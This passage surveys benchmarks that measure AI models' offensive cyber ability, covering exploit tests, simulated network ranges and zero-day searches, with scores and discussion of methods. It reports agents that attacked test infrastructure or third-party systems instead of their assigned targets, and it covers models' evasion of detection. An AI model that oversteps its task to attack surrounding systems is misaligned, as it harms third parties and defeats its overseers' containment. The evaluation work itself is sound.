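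Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 also depends on the measure. It had 31% more successes but captured only 8% more flags, because GPT-5.5 used an unintended flaw more often. Agents that did this had usually come across a more useful flaw near the one they were given. In a few cases, they decided the given flaw was unexploitable and searched for another. An attacker would not care which flaw worked, so the flag count is the better measure of danger. The success count is more useful to a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is.

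The judges were fairly reliable. On 58 attempts that experts had labelled, the judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, and the one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 56 times. Both times the Claude judge disagreed, it had accepted an exploit that used an unrelated flaw. Both judges checked most results, and people settled disagreements, but only the Claude judge checked Mythos Preview's. The experts had rejected 28 of the 58 attempts, so the Claude judge wrongly accepted about 7% of those. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, too few to change the ranking.

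Other conditions matter more. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions that the other models lacked. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited, which helps explain why Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even with deployment safeguards disabled. When the team turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, 88% of them before the agent had used a tool.

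The time limit affected strong models most. In a separate run with six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours. The leading models also solved different tasks, with 56 solved only by Mythos Preview and 26 only by GPT-5.5. Different strategies may explain this, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but with one attempt per task, chance alone would produce some of the difference.

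### What the two designs favour

The benchmarks differ in almost every choice a designer has to make:

| Choice | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Help with the flaw | Patch | Input that triggers the flaw |
| Result | 16 capabilities | Success or failure |
| Check | Automatic | Automatic flag check, then an agent as judge |
| Limit | 300 turns | Two hours |
| Mitigations | On | Off in the main test |
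| Attempts | Best of three | One |
| Scaffold | Mainly a uniform runner | Developer's own tool |

A ladder of capabilities separates models that never complete an exploit and shows where they get stuck. But a model can score a high percentage without producing a usable attack. Epoch AI plots the average share of the 16 capabilities, so a model that mastered the three lower tiers but never left the sandbox would score 9/16, or 56%. ExploitGym's pass/fail score is easier to interpret, but four of the seven models tested solved 15 or fewer of its 898 tasks, so their scores differ little.

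Automatic checks make grading more consistent. Lee and Brumley consider this especially important if developers use the score as a reward in training, where random grading errors would make learning less efficient. However, their code-execution check works only for V8 and rejects some genuine exploits that run their final instructions in a different part of the program. ExploitGym's flag works on any target, and its judge can identify which flaw the agent used, though it occasionally makes mistakes.

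A turn limit favours models that do a lot in each turn, while a time limit favours fast models and fast providers. In Lee and Brumley's results, the time models took to reach the same tier varied more than tenfold, but the number of turns varied only about twofold, so turns are the fairer basis for comparing models. A time limit may be closer to an attacker's situation, since someone exploiting a newly published flaw has to finish before users install the fix.

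Testing with mitigations on is more realistic, while turning them off makes it possible to measure progress in weaker models and to see how much protection the mitigations provide. Mitigations alone don't explain why results differ between the two benchmarks, because even with them on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 9% of those in ExploitGym (17 of 185). ExploitBench allowed three attempts and showed the model the patch. ExploitGym also includes many V8 flaws found by fuzzing, some of which may be impossible to exploit. A model's score on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on the other.

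### Scores since May 2026

Scores on ExploitBench rose quickly. At launch, according to The Decoder, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of the 16 capabilities with coaching and 9.55 (about 60%) without it. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 (34%).

In July, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used the benchmark to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer, Moonshot, was about to release with open weights. Kimi K3 scored 32%, above the 24% of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in cyber tasks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reports. They also produced complete exploits, achieving code execution, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 produced none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, so its failures reflect a lack of skill rather than refusals.

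In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% for the new model of that name. The table gives the results OpenAI published for it and other recent models. For the first two tests, OpenAI ran its own models without production safeguards.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | V8 flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
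| Claude Fable 5.1 (version with fewer safeguards) | – | 30.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (version with fewer safeguards) | – | 28.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |

A score of 100% means Astra reached every capability, including code execution, on all 41 flaws. Some attempts may still have failed if OpenAI followed the original method of combining attempts. Either way, four months after its release, ExploitBench can no longer measure improvement among the strongest models.

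The flaws and written analyses of them are public, so Astra may have learned about them in training. Lee and Brumley's random challenges defeat copied exploits that use fixed addresses, but the researchers do not claim to have ruled out memorisation. At least one of the earlier results is hard to explain by memorisation. The public exploits for one flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that nearly always worked. It used a plan that Lee had once discussed privately with the developer of an earlier exploit, and that both had dismissed as too complex.

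OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an internal version of the benchmark with 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The targets include official Chrome releases for Linux. To succeed, the agent must achieve code execution through the specified flaw. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time.

The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't measure the effect of memorisation, because the two tests differ in other ways. Since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the new score is presumably an average over several attempts, which is stricter than counting the best one. OpenAI also notes that some of the new flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. Scoring the old and new flaws by the same rule would give a cleaner comparison. The results on the new set do show that Astra can exploit flaws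 that became public only recently, and does so much more often than its predecessor.

OpenAI, however, attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% to the 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% for the same model at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Using the higher score reduces Astra's advantage from about seven times to a little over three. Astra also used fewer tokens, about 75,000 at its best result compared with nearly 140,000 for Sol, according to ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team.

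During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. With strong models, it is therefore hard to separate exploiting a known flaw from discovering a new one. The unintended exploits in ExploitGym were an earlier sign of this. OpenAI used Astra's results on these tests as part of its evidence for rating the model's cyber capability as Critical.

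ExploitGym is still hard enough to separate models. Astra's 42.4% is about 380 of the 898 instances, compared with 239 solved by all the original experiments combined. Nobody knows how many of the 898 are exploitable. The comparison with May is inexact because OpenAI removed the time limit for its own models, though OpenAI says they work fast enough that this makes little difference.

ExploitGym has been difficult to run safely. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, agents taking the test compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI then adapted the hardest tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of the assigned target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about half the trials (56% in one OpenAI report and 48% in another). Astra never did, and still solved some tasks legitimately.

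## Attacks across a whole simulated network

Even a complete exploit usually gives an attacker control of only one program or one machine. The data or equipment the attacker wants is often elsewhere on the network, and reaching it requires taking over more accounts, exploiting more flaws and doing a lot of searching. Testers use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines, to find out whether a model can reach such a target.

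### What a range adds to a single task

On a range, unlike in most capture-the-flag challenges, the agent has to find out which machines exist and decide which ones to spend time on, when most may be irrelevant to the attack. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total, of which 113 are decoys that play no part in the intended attack.

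The agent also has to use what it learns on one machine, such as a password, to get into others. Irregular calls this kind of coordination "orchestration" and reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to do them in sequence or fix problems they caused.

A simple calculation shows why long sequences are hard. If an attack has n steps that must all succeed, and the agent completes each one with probability p regardless of the others, its chance of finishing is

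P(finish) = pⁿ.

An agent that succeeds at each of n = 32 steps with probability p = 0.9 has about a 3% chance of finishing. If it notices every failure and can retry the step once, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the chance of finishing rises to about 72%. Real steps vary in difficulty and depend on one another, so these figures are only illustrative. They show how two models with similar scores on short tasks could differ greatly on a range if one recovers from errors better.

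Ranges take a lot of work to build, so testers have few of them. When AISI estimated how long a task models can complete, it left out its ranges because it had only two at the time. A result on one range may also depend on that network's software and settings.

Earlier research had moved towards such settings through penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises an attack on its own systems to find weaknesses. Liu and colleagues mention PentestGPT and Incalmo, two agents that used penetration-testing tools in interactive environments. Incalmo was an early attempt at attacks across several machines. The open tests that Liu and colleagues compare with their own are narrower. PentestGPT's has 13 tasks and one from the company XBOW has 104, and neither covers what an attacker does after taking over the first machine.

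### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges are small networks without active defences. The agent starts with access to the network, so neither range tests whether it could break in from outside. AISI also deliberately built an exploitable route through each network, which guarantees that a solution exists and provides a list of steps for measuring partial progress.

The Last Ones is a 32-step range that simulates a corporate network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps, just over half the range. A pass/fail score would not show this partial progress.

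AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version and GPT-5.5 each finished it in 3 of 10. These samples are too small to rank the models with confidence. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

The results on Cooling Tower also suggest that the newer version was stronger. This range simulates an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI notes that its estimate of what the best models can do can change noticeably with a later version of the same model. A test result therefore applies to only one version of a model,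 and outside testers may need to repeat their work if the developer continues training after they finish.

### Larger token budgets

AISI lets an agent use up to 100 million tokens in one attempt at a range, 40 times the standard limit on its narrow tasks. It plots the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones against tokens used. AISI concludes that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, and that recent models benefit more from higher limits than older models do.

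On a cyber range, a capable agent can use extra tokens to examine more machines or try another approach when one fails, while a weaker agent may use them to repeat its mistakes. A test with a small token budget can therefore make two models look more alike than they are, and a failure shows only that the model did not succeed within that budget.

On a long network attack, ten attempts with 10 million tokens each could give a very different result from one attempt with 100 million. Each new attempt has to repeat the early steps, while a longer attempt can continue from the machines the agent already controls. To compare scores from two ranges, a reader needs to know both the number of attempts and the token budget for each.

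### Zero Energy

After a model finished The Last Ones, AISI built a series of harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as having undergone a security design review and threat modelling, in which designers work out who might attack and how. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Designing, building and securing it took five months.

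The main difference from the earlier ranges is that AISI did not plant a route through the network. The agent has to find unintended weaknesses, as an attacker on a real network would. The drawback is that AISI could not be sure in advance that a solution existed, so if every model had failed, it could not have told whether the models lacked skill or the network had no usable weakness. The successful runs show that a usable weakness exists, so the failures of other models are better evidence that those models lacked skill.

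AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

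A model with a perfect record in 12 runs may still fail sometimes. By the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, the true success rate could be as low as 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 74% for GPT-6 Astra. The results therefore don't show which model is more reliable.

GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster than GPT-6 Astra, with a median time 64% shorter and a median cost 61% lower. Dividing median cost by median time gives about $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model cost less mainly because it finished sooner.

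The figures in most headlines, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some coverage also compared the five-hour run with the five months of work on the range, but as Thesis9 points out, that compares solving the test with building it. A useful comparison with people would require experts to attempt the same network, and neither Thesis9 nor Constantin reports such an attempt.

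The way the models worked also surprised AISI. Both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming and testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its ranges before and called it "original and experimental security research". This matters because a model that can only apply familiar techniques should fail on a network without familiar weaknesses. However, the observation is qualitative and comes from a single network, Zero Energy.

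### How far the Zero Energy result applies

A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do inside a network, but provides little evidence about whether they could get in from the internet. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test attacks starting outside and inside the network separately.

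The error does little to weaken the comparison with The Last Ones, since agents on that range also start with access. Zero Energy differs mainly in having stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI considers it significantly harder but can't say by how much.

Several other features made the test different from a real attack:

- The network is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. An attacker would have fewer ways in on such a network, but also fewer machines to search.
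- The models had no internet access. A real attacker could look up documentation and download tools, so this condition probably made the test harder.
- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect how the public versions perform.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team watched it or responded.

AISI describes the results as a lower bound on what the models can do. This is reasonable for the skills that the range tests, because a model that solves every run has not reached its limit. It is less clear that the results are a lower bound for attacks on a real company, because the missing defenders and the easier start could both make the test easier than reality.

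OpenAI's own tests gave a similar result for Sol, the oldest of the three models. In its safety report on the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI wrote that Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. A model can reach Critical, OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, in one of two ways, and one is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. AISI says that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached Critical.

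Whether they do depends partly on what counts as hardened. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's observed abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This does not contradict AISI's findings. Irregular's judgement draws heavily on tests against current commercial and open-source products, in which Astra solved none of the hardest group of challenges. Zero Energy is a network that follows many good security practices, but such a network can still have a weak point in how its parts fit together. OpenAI's definition does not say which of these standards a target must meet.

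### CyScenarioBench: scenarios from real incidents

Irregular's private benchmark, CyScenarioBench, measures the same kind of ability with several shorter scenarios instead of one large network. The company starts from real incidents and identifies the attackers' decisions, their constraints and the conditions they faced. It turns these into an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and different ways of reaching it as branches. For each step, Irregular records what the attacker must have done first and what skills are required. It then builds a new environment around the tree, so that a model can't succeed by remembering a published account of the incident.

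The benchmark has three levels. A task tests one skill, such as adjusting a piece of code. A path is a sequence of steps along one branch of the tree. A campaign is a full attack with obstacles, incomplete information and several possible routes. By comparing the levels, Irregular can distinguish a model that lacks a skill from one that has the skills but can't combine them.

Some scenarios include elements that AISI's ranges lack. In some, simulated employees with varying levels of caution respond to attempts to deceive them. In others, the model has to get information from recordings of meetings. Irregular also says that the environments contain monitoring tools that react to the attacker's actions.

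Irregular's results show rapid progress by OpenAI models, from an average success rate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. The benchmark is therefore close to saturation if one success counts as solving a scenario, but the average success rate can still distinguish between stronger models.

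Astra solves Zero Energy, a carefully secured network, on every attempt, but succeeds in 59% of its attempts at Irregular's scenarios. The simulated employees and monitoring tools in those scenarios may explain some of the failures, but the two tests may also differ in budgets and starting conditions. Outsiders can't check, because Irregular's scenarios are private.

Irregular acknowledges that its environments can't fully reproduce the people and defences of a real organisation, that its methods for tracking how errors build up over a long attack are still crude, and that the benchmark doesn't fully cover attacks by several cooperating agents. The benchmark records how models fail, such as by choosing the wrong branch or planning a step that the network's state makes impossible. The published results for Astra give only success rates, although the reasons for failure would be more useful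 to a defender.

### AgentCyberRange: open ranges with decoys

AgentCyberRange, from Fudan University, is an open alternative, so other researchers can run it and inspect its networks. One part tests attacks on public-facing websites, and a separate part tests post-exploitation, which is what an attacker does after first gaining access.

The web part contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications. Eighteen are zero-days, 56 were already public and 36 are synthetic. The agent gets only the application's address and can take up to 150 steps. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, found an average of 16.1% of the vulnerabilities per attempt and 28.2% in at least one of three attempts. Its main problem was incomplete exploration. It found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away.

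The post-exploitation part has eight networks with 156 machines. Only 43 of the machines belong to an intended attack route. The agent has to work out which ones and take control of them one after another, using what it finds on each. Some machines restart periodically, so the agent also has to keep its access through restarts. A program checks for markers on each machine to determine how far the agent got and whether it had ordinary or administrator rights.

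Liu and colleagues allowed 500 steps and two hours per task. Each model ran in its developer's own coding tool where one existed, and otherwise in Claude Code. These are the post-exploitation results when the agent receives only the address of the entry point:

| Model | One attempt | Average of three attempts | Solved in at least one of three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
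| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

Liu and colleagues label the average of three attempts "Pass@3 (Avg.)", but it estimates what is usually called pass@1. The last column is pass@3. Ranking models on one attempt can be misleading. The first column alone would have put Qwen 3.7 Max second and Opus 4.7 joint fourth. Opus 4.7's scores exclude twelve attempts that ended in refusals.

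GPT-5.5's scores on AISI's The Last Ones and on AgentCyberRange are similar but measure different things. On The Last Ones, it took over the whole network in 30% of attempts. In AgentCyberRange, it completed 31.7% of the tasks, with partial progress through a network counting towards the total. The best agents there took over almost everything on some networks and never got beyond the entry point on others.

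GPT-5.5's score rose from 31.7% to 46.3% when the agent also received a map of the network and details of its weaknesses. More than half of the tasks remained unsolved even with this information. Finding flaws is only part of the difficulty, because the agent must also exploit them and move from one machine to the next.

Two problems were common in the records of failed attempts. Agents wasted many steps on machines with no usable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have started with the services and credentials most likely to provide further access. Agents also searched poorly after taking over a system. In one network, they took over an internal wiki but did not search it systematically for information that would have let them into the next system. A test with a single target would not reveal these failures of judgement.

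The two-hour limit may also have lowered the scores. The average attempt lasted between 81 and 111 minutes, depending on the model, so some attempts probably ran out of time. The median successful run on Zero Energy lasted many times longer. AgentCyberRange therefore measures what models can do quickly better than what they could do with a day or more. Its published results do not include the Astra models.

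AgentCyberRange also doesn't show how often an agent could break in through a website and then take over the network behind it, because it scores the two parts separately. AISI's ranges don't show this either, because their agents start with access. In some attacks, the hardest part may be moving from the website into the network, when the attacker has one unreliable foothold and knows almost nothing about the network.

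### Attacks without defenders

The biggest gap in these tests is the lack of defenders who notice an attack and respond. A security team can disconnect a machine, cancel a stolen password or block the connection the attacker is using. The tests differ in how much of this they simulate:

| Test | Defences that the agent faces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | No active defences | 6 of 10 runs (newer Mythos Preview) |
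| Cooling Tower | No active defences | 3 of 10 runs (newer Mythos Preview) |
| Zero Energy | Automated controls, but nobody responding | 12 of 12 runs (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| CyScenarioBench | Monitoring tools that react, and simulated employees | 59% on average (GPT-6 Astra) |
| AgentCyberRange | On some networks, antivirus software, decoy services that reveal intruders, or a simulated defender | 31.7% of post-exploitation tasks (GPT-5.5) |

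The two tests with reactive defences have lower scores than Zero Energy, but this does not show that the defences lowered them, because the models, budgets and networks also differ. A clean experiment would run the same model on the same network with the defences on and off, as ExploitGym tests exploits with and without mitigations.

Even a small risk of detection would matter over a long attack. If each of 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of setting off an alarm that led to a response, an attacker would complete them all without triggering a response only 19% of the time. A security team that works around the clock would have a good chance to intervene during GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours, but an organisation that checks its alerts only during office hours might learn of the attack after it was over.

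There is some evidence that models are worse at avoiding detection than at attacking. In AgentCyberRange, a language model defends selected networks and reacts to suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins. Liu and colleagues found that agents repeatedly triggered decoy services and left warnings in the logs. In *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026), each of eight models completed tasks without a lapse in stealth in at most 54% of runs.

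Irregular's results suggest that this weakness has persisted as models have improved at other things. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the average score on CyScenarioBench more than doubled, but the score on Irregular's separate evasion challenges only rose from 51% to 52%, which Irregular calls essentially unchanged. The evasion challenges belong to a suite of only 22 challenges, so this is fairly weak evidence about evasion in general.

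Defenders would not necessarily stop most of these attacks. An agent has no reason to avoid detection on a range where nobody responds, so its behaviour there doesn't show how stealthy it could be. The agents in AgentCyberRange adapted when antivirus software removed their files, and the Astra models got past the automated controls on Zero Energy. These results suggest that automated tools alone are not a dependable barrier. How much human defenders would add is still unknown.

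AISI has said it plans to add active defences to its ranges. This will make scores harder to interpret, because they will depend on the defender as well as the attacker. A simulated defender that blocks everything unusual would stop most attacks, but on a real network it would also lock out employees. To account for this, testers would have to simulate ordinary users and count how often the defender disrupts their work. An attacker could also hide among these users' normal activity, which Zero Energy lacked because it had no real users.

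## Tests against current products with unknown flaws

Some evaluators now run models against current versions of products people use, such as phones, browsers and databases. Nobody knows beforehand whether the target has a usable vulnerability, or where it might be. These products differ from Zero Energy, a network that AISI built for a test without planting a route through it.

### Why evaluators gave up the answer key

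When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it wrote that the model had mostly saturated its existing benchmarks, and that tests on known vulnerabilities make it hard to tell new ability from a remembered solution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one example, an ExploitBench task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to achieve code execution.

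A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has published. Current products are also realistic targets, with all the code and most of the defences an attacker would face.

The simplest approach is to let a model search for zero-days and count what it finds. Irregular accepts such finds as strong evidence of capability but doesn't consider the search a benchmark, because the result depends on the choice of product, the timing, the tools, the operator and luck. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic describe their company's own zero-day searches as qualitative evidence and would prefer precise quantitative tests. With FrontierCyber, Irregular tries to provide such a test by keeping the real products and holding everything else about the test constant.

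The price is that nobody knows the maximum score. If a share q of the challenges can be solved at all, and a model solves a share p of those, its score is

s = q × p.

A score of 38% could come from a model that solves 38% of the challenges when all are solvable, or from one that solves 76% of the solvable challenges when only half can be solved. When two models attempt the same challenges, the solvable share cancels out of the ratio between their scores. A test like this is therefore better for comparing models than for showing how close any of them is to the highest possible score.

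### Choosing targets and setting goals

Each FrontierCyber challenge has three parts, which Irregular calls the environment, the objective and the configuration.

The test environment consists of the product and its setup. Irregular keeps phones and routers on racks where it can reset them between runs. Its software targets include the databases PostgreSQL and MongoDB and the media library FFmpeg. It installs software as real users would, for example by putting an image library inside a service that processes uploaded files. One extra browser extension or default app can create or remove a route into the system.

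The objective is a result an attacker would want, such as reading a phone's messages, running code on a server or keeping access after a reboot. Every model has the same objective and can reach it by any route. The configuration is what the agent starts with, including its access, tools, credentials and time or token budget. In one phone challenge the agent might control an app with no special permissions, while in another it can only send the phone a text message.

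Some challenges use an older version of a product with a known vulnerability, and these test exploitation rather than discovery. Irregular labels them separately within the benchmark, but its published totals combine both kinds, so the number of solved challenges is not the number of zero-days found.

### Scoring without an answer key

As in a CTF, a model succeeds by retrieving a hidden value, which does not show how hard the challenge was. Testers who plant a flaw know roughly how hard it is to find. Because these flaws are unknown, Irregular has to estimate the difficulty, and it sorts challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite before any model attempts them. It considers the programming language, how closely experts have examined the code, how often people have found flaws in it, how many steps an attack would probably need, and how strong the mitigations are.

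For a phone or router, Irregular starts from the most similar piece of software and adjusts its score:

difficulty = software score × entry-point factor × objective factor × device factor.

After the runs, Irregular compares these predictions with what the models achieved. Experts also review partial progress, such as when a model finds a real vulnerability but can't use it to reach the objective. Irregular plants markers in the environment to detect such progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone whose browser shouldn't be able to see other apps. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past a restriction. A language model helps analyse the records, but it can't count a run as a full solution without the hidden value.

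Because products keep changing, Irregular records each version of the benchmark as a snapshot. It compares models only on the same snapshot and at the same time, since a flaw published between two runs would make the second one easier. An answer can also become public just before a run. In one challenge, according to Irregular, developers had added a fix to the product's public source code 55 minutes before GPT-5.6 Sol started. Sol noticed the change and solved the challenge five hours after the fix appeared. Users received the fix four days later. The run tested speed realistically, but it did not test whether Sol could find the flaw without a clue.

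### Disclosure and containment

Publishing a zero-day could harm the product's users, so Irregular reports the flaws it finds to the vendors and withholds the technical details. Outsiders therefore can't yet check its most important results.

Developers follow different rules when their own models find flaws. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review each report before OpenAI sends it privately, and sets no fixed deadline for publication. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a limit, currently 90 days. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and after 45 days otherwise, or as soon as a patch is out. Its policy covers closed-source software only where Anthropic is authorised to test it.

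Handling the reports takes far more human effort than finding the flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's searches of open-source software had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review, and knew of patches for only 629, or 12%. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a mailing-list thread in which Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, describes a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. A benchmark that runs many models against the same products adds to this work.

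Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding before it can reveal the details. Anyone can later check that the details match the fingerprint. Benchmarks could use the same method to let others verify their results once vendors have fixed the flaws.

Testers must also keep the model away from systems outside the test. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real computer systems during tests involving Irregular. Irregular attributed all three companies' incidents to the same fault in its test environment. According to OpenAI, Irregular tested Astra in isolated environments without public internet access.

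### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

Irregular's first results were mainly qualitative. Models solved some challenges and made partial progress on others. Newer generations did measurably better. On one phone, a model combined several vulnerabilities to reach private information.

Figures followed with the tests of OpenAI's models. The table combines the results that OpenAI published for the earlier test with those that Irregular published for the later one:

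| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.5, earlier test | GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier test | GPT-5.6 Sol, later test | GPT-6 Astra, later test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 7% | 11% | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 6% | 13% | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 4% | 6% | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 11 of 205 (5%) | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Sol solved 10% of the challenges in the earlier test and 15% in the later one. The set of challenges changed between the tests, so only the last two columns compare Sol and Astra fairly. On the same snapshot, Astra solved about 2.5 times as many challenges as Sol. Comparing Astra with Sol's earlier score would have made the improvement look almost fourfold.

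The difficulty predictions were not very accurate. In the later test, both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and Sol solved a smaller share of the Easy challenges than of any other group except Elite. The Elite challenges do seem to be harder. If Astra had the same 39% chance of solving each of the seven Elite challenges as it had on the Hard ones, it would fail all seven only about 3% of the time. But some or all of the seven may have no solution, so these failures don't show how close Astra is to solving such challenges.

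Sol found serious zero-days in a widely used database and in current phones, but Irregular notes that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe ones. The advance from Sol to Astra was larger, with Astra finding and exploiting several zero-days that Sol had missed. OpenAI reports Irregular's estimate that, across all its tests, a success with Astra cost about a third as much as one with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

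Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". In one example, Astra achieved code execution in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox for that challenge. An attacker targeting an ordinary installation would also have needed to escape the sandbox.

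### OpenAI's tests on a hardened browser and operating system

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model Astra had fully compromised a hardened browser, escaping the browser's sandbox and running commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI also reported that, on a hardened operating system, Astra had gone from an ordinary user account to root, the account with complete control. OpenAI cited both results when it rated the model's cyber capability as Critical.

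The tests were meant to show what Astra could do without human guidance. OpenAI's experts set the goal, watched for safety problems and validated the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the target's source code, standard research tools and web access, and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents.

Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the mitigations in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours, but it started from an existing account on the machine, so it doesn't show that Astra could have broken in from outside.

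Sol had failed a similar OpenAI test called VulnLMP. It searched hardened software for days and found promising memory errors, but never built a complete exploit. OpenAI mainly blamed poor judgement about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something useful. Astra's success therefore probably reflects a real improvement in exploit development, although the conditions of the two tests were not identical.

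A smaller OpenAI test, Sandbox Bench, supports this. It has 22 isolated challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and Sol on one. Astra did best on runtimes, the software in which other programs run, succeeding on four of five, compared with five of the 14 programs that read files.

### Why the two accounts differ

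Irregular's "no fully hardened targets" and OpenAI's "full compromise" can both be correct, because the tests differed in almost every respect:

| Condition | FrontierCyber | OpenAI's expert-led tests |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 226 challenges on a wide range of software and devices | A few hardened products, including a browser and an operating system |
| Information supplied | Varies by challenge | Source code and working builds |
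| Internet access | None | Yes |
| Effort | Budget fixed for each challenge | Up to 64 subagents and 41 hours for the browser |
| Success | Hidden value retrieved | Working exploit, validated by experts |

The extra effort is probably a large part of the explanation. An agent that can follow dozens of leads for more than a day is much more likely to find the rare flaw that lets it through several layers of defence. Having the source code would help too. Nobody has published an experiment that separates these effects, such as a test of Astra on the Elite challenges under OpenAI's conditions.

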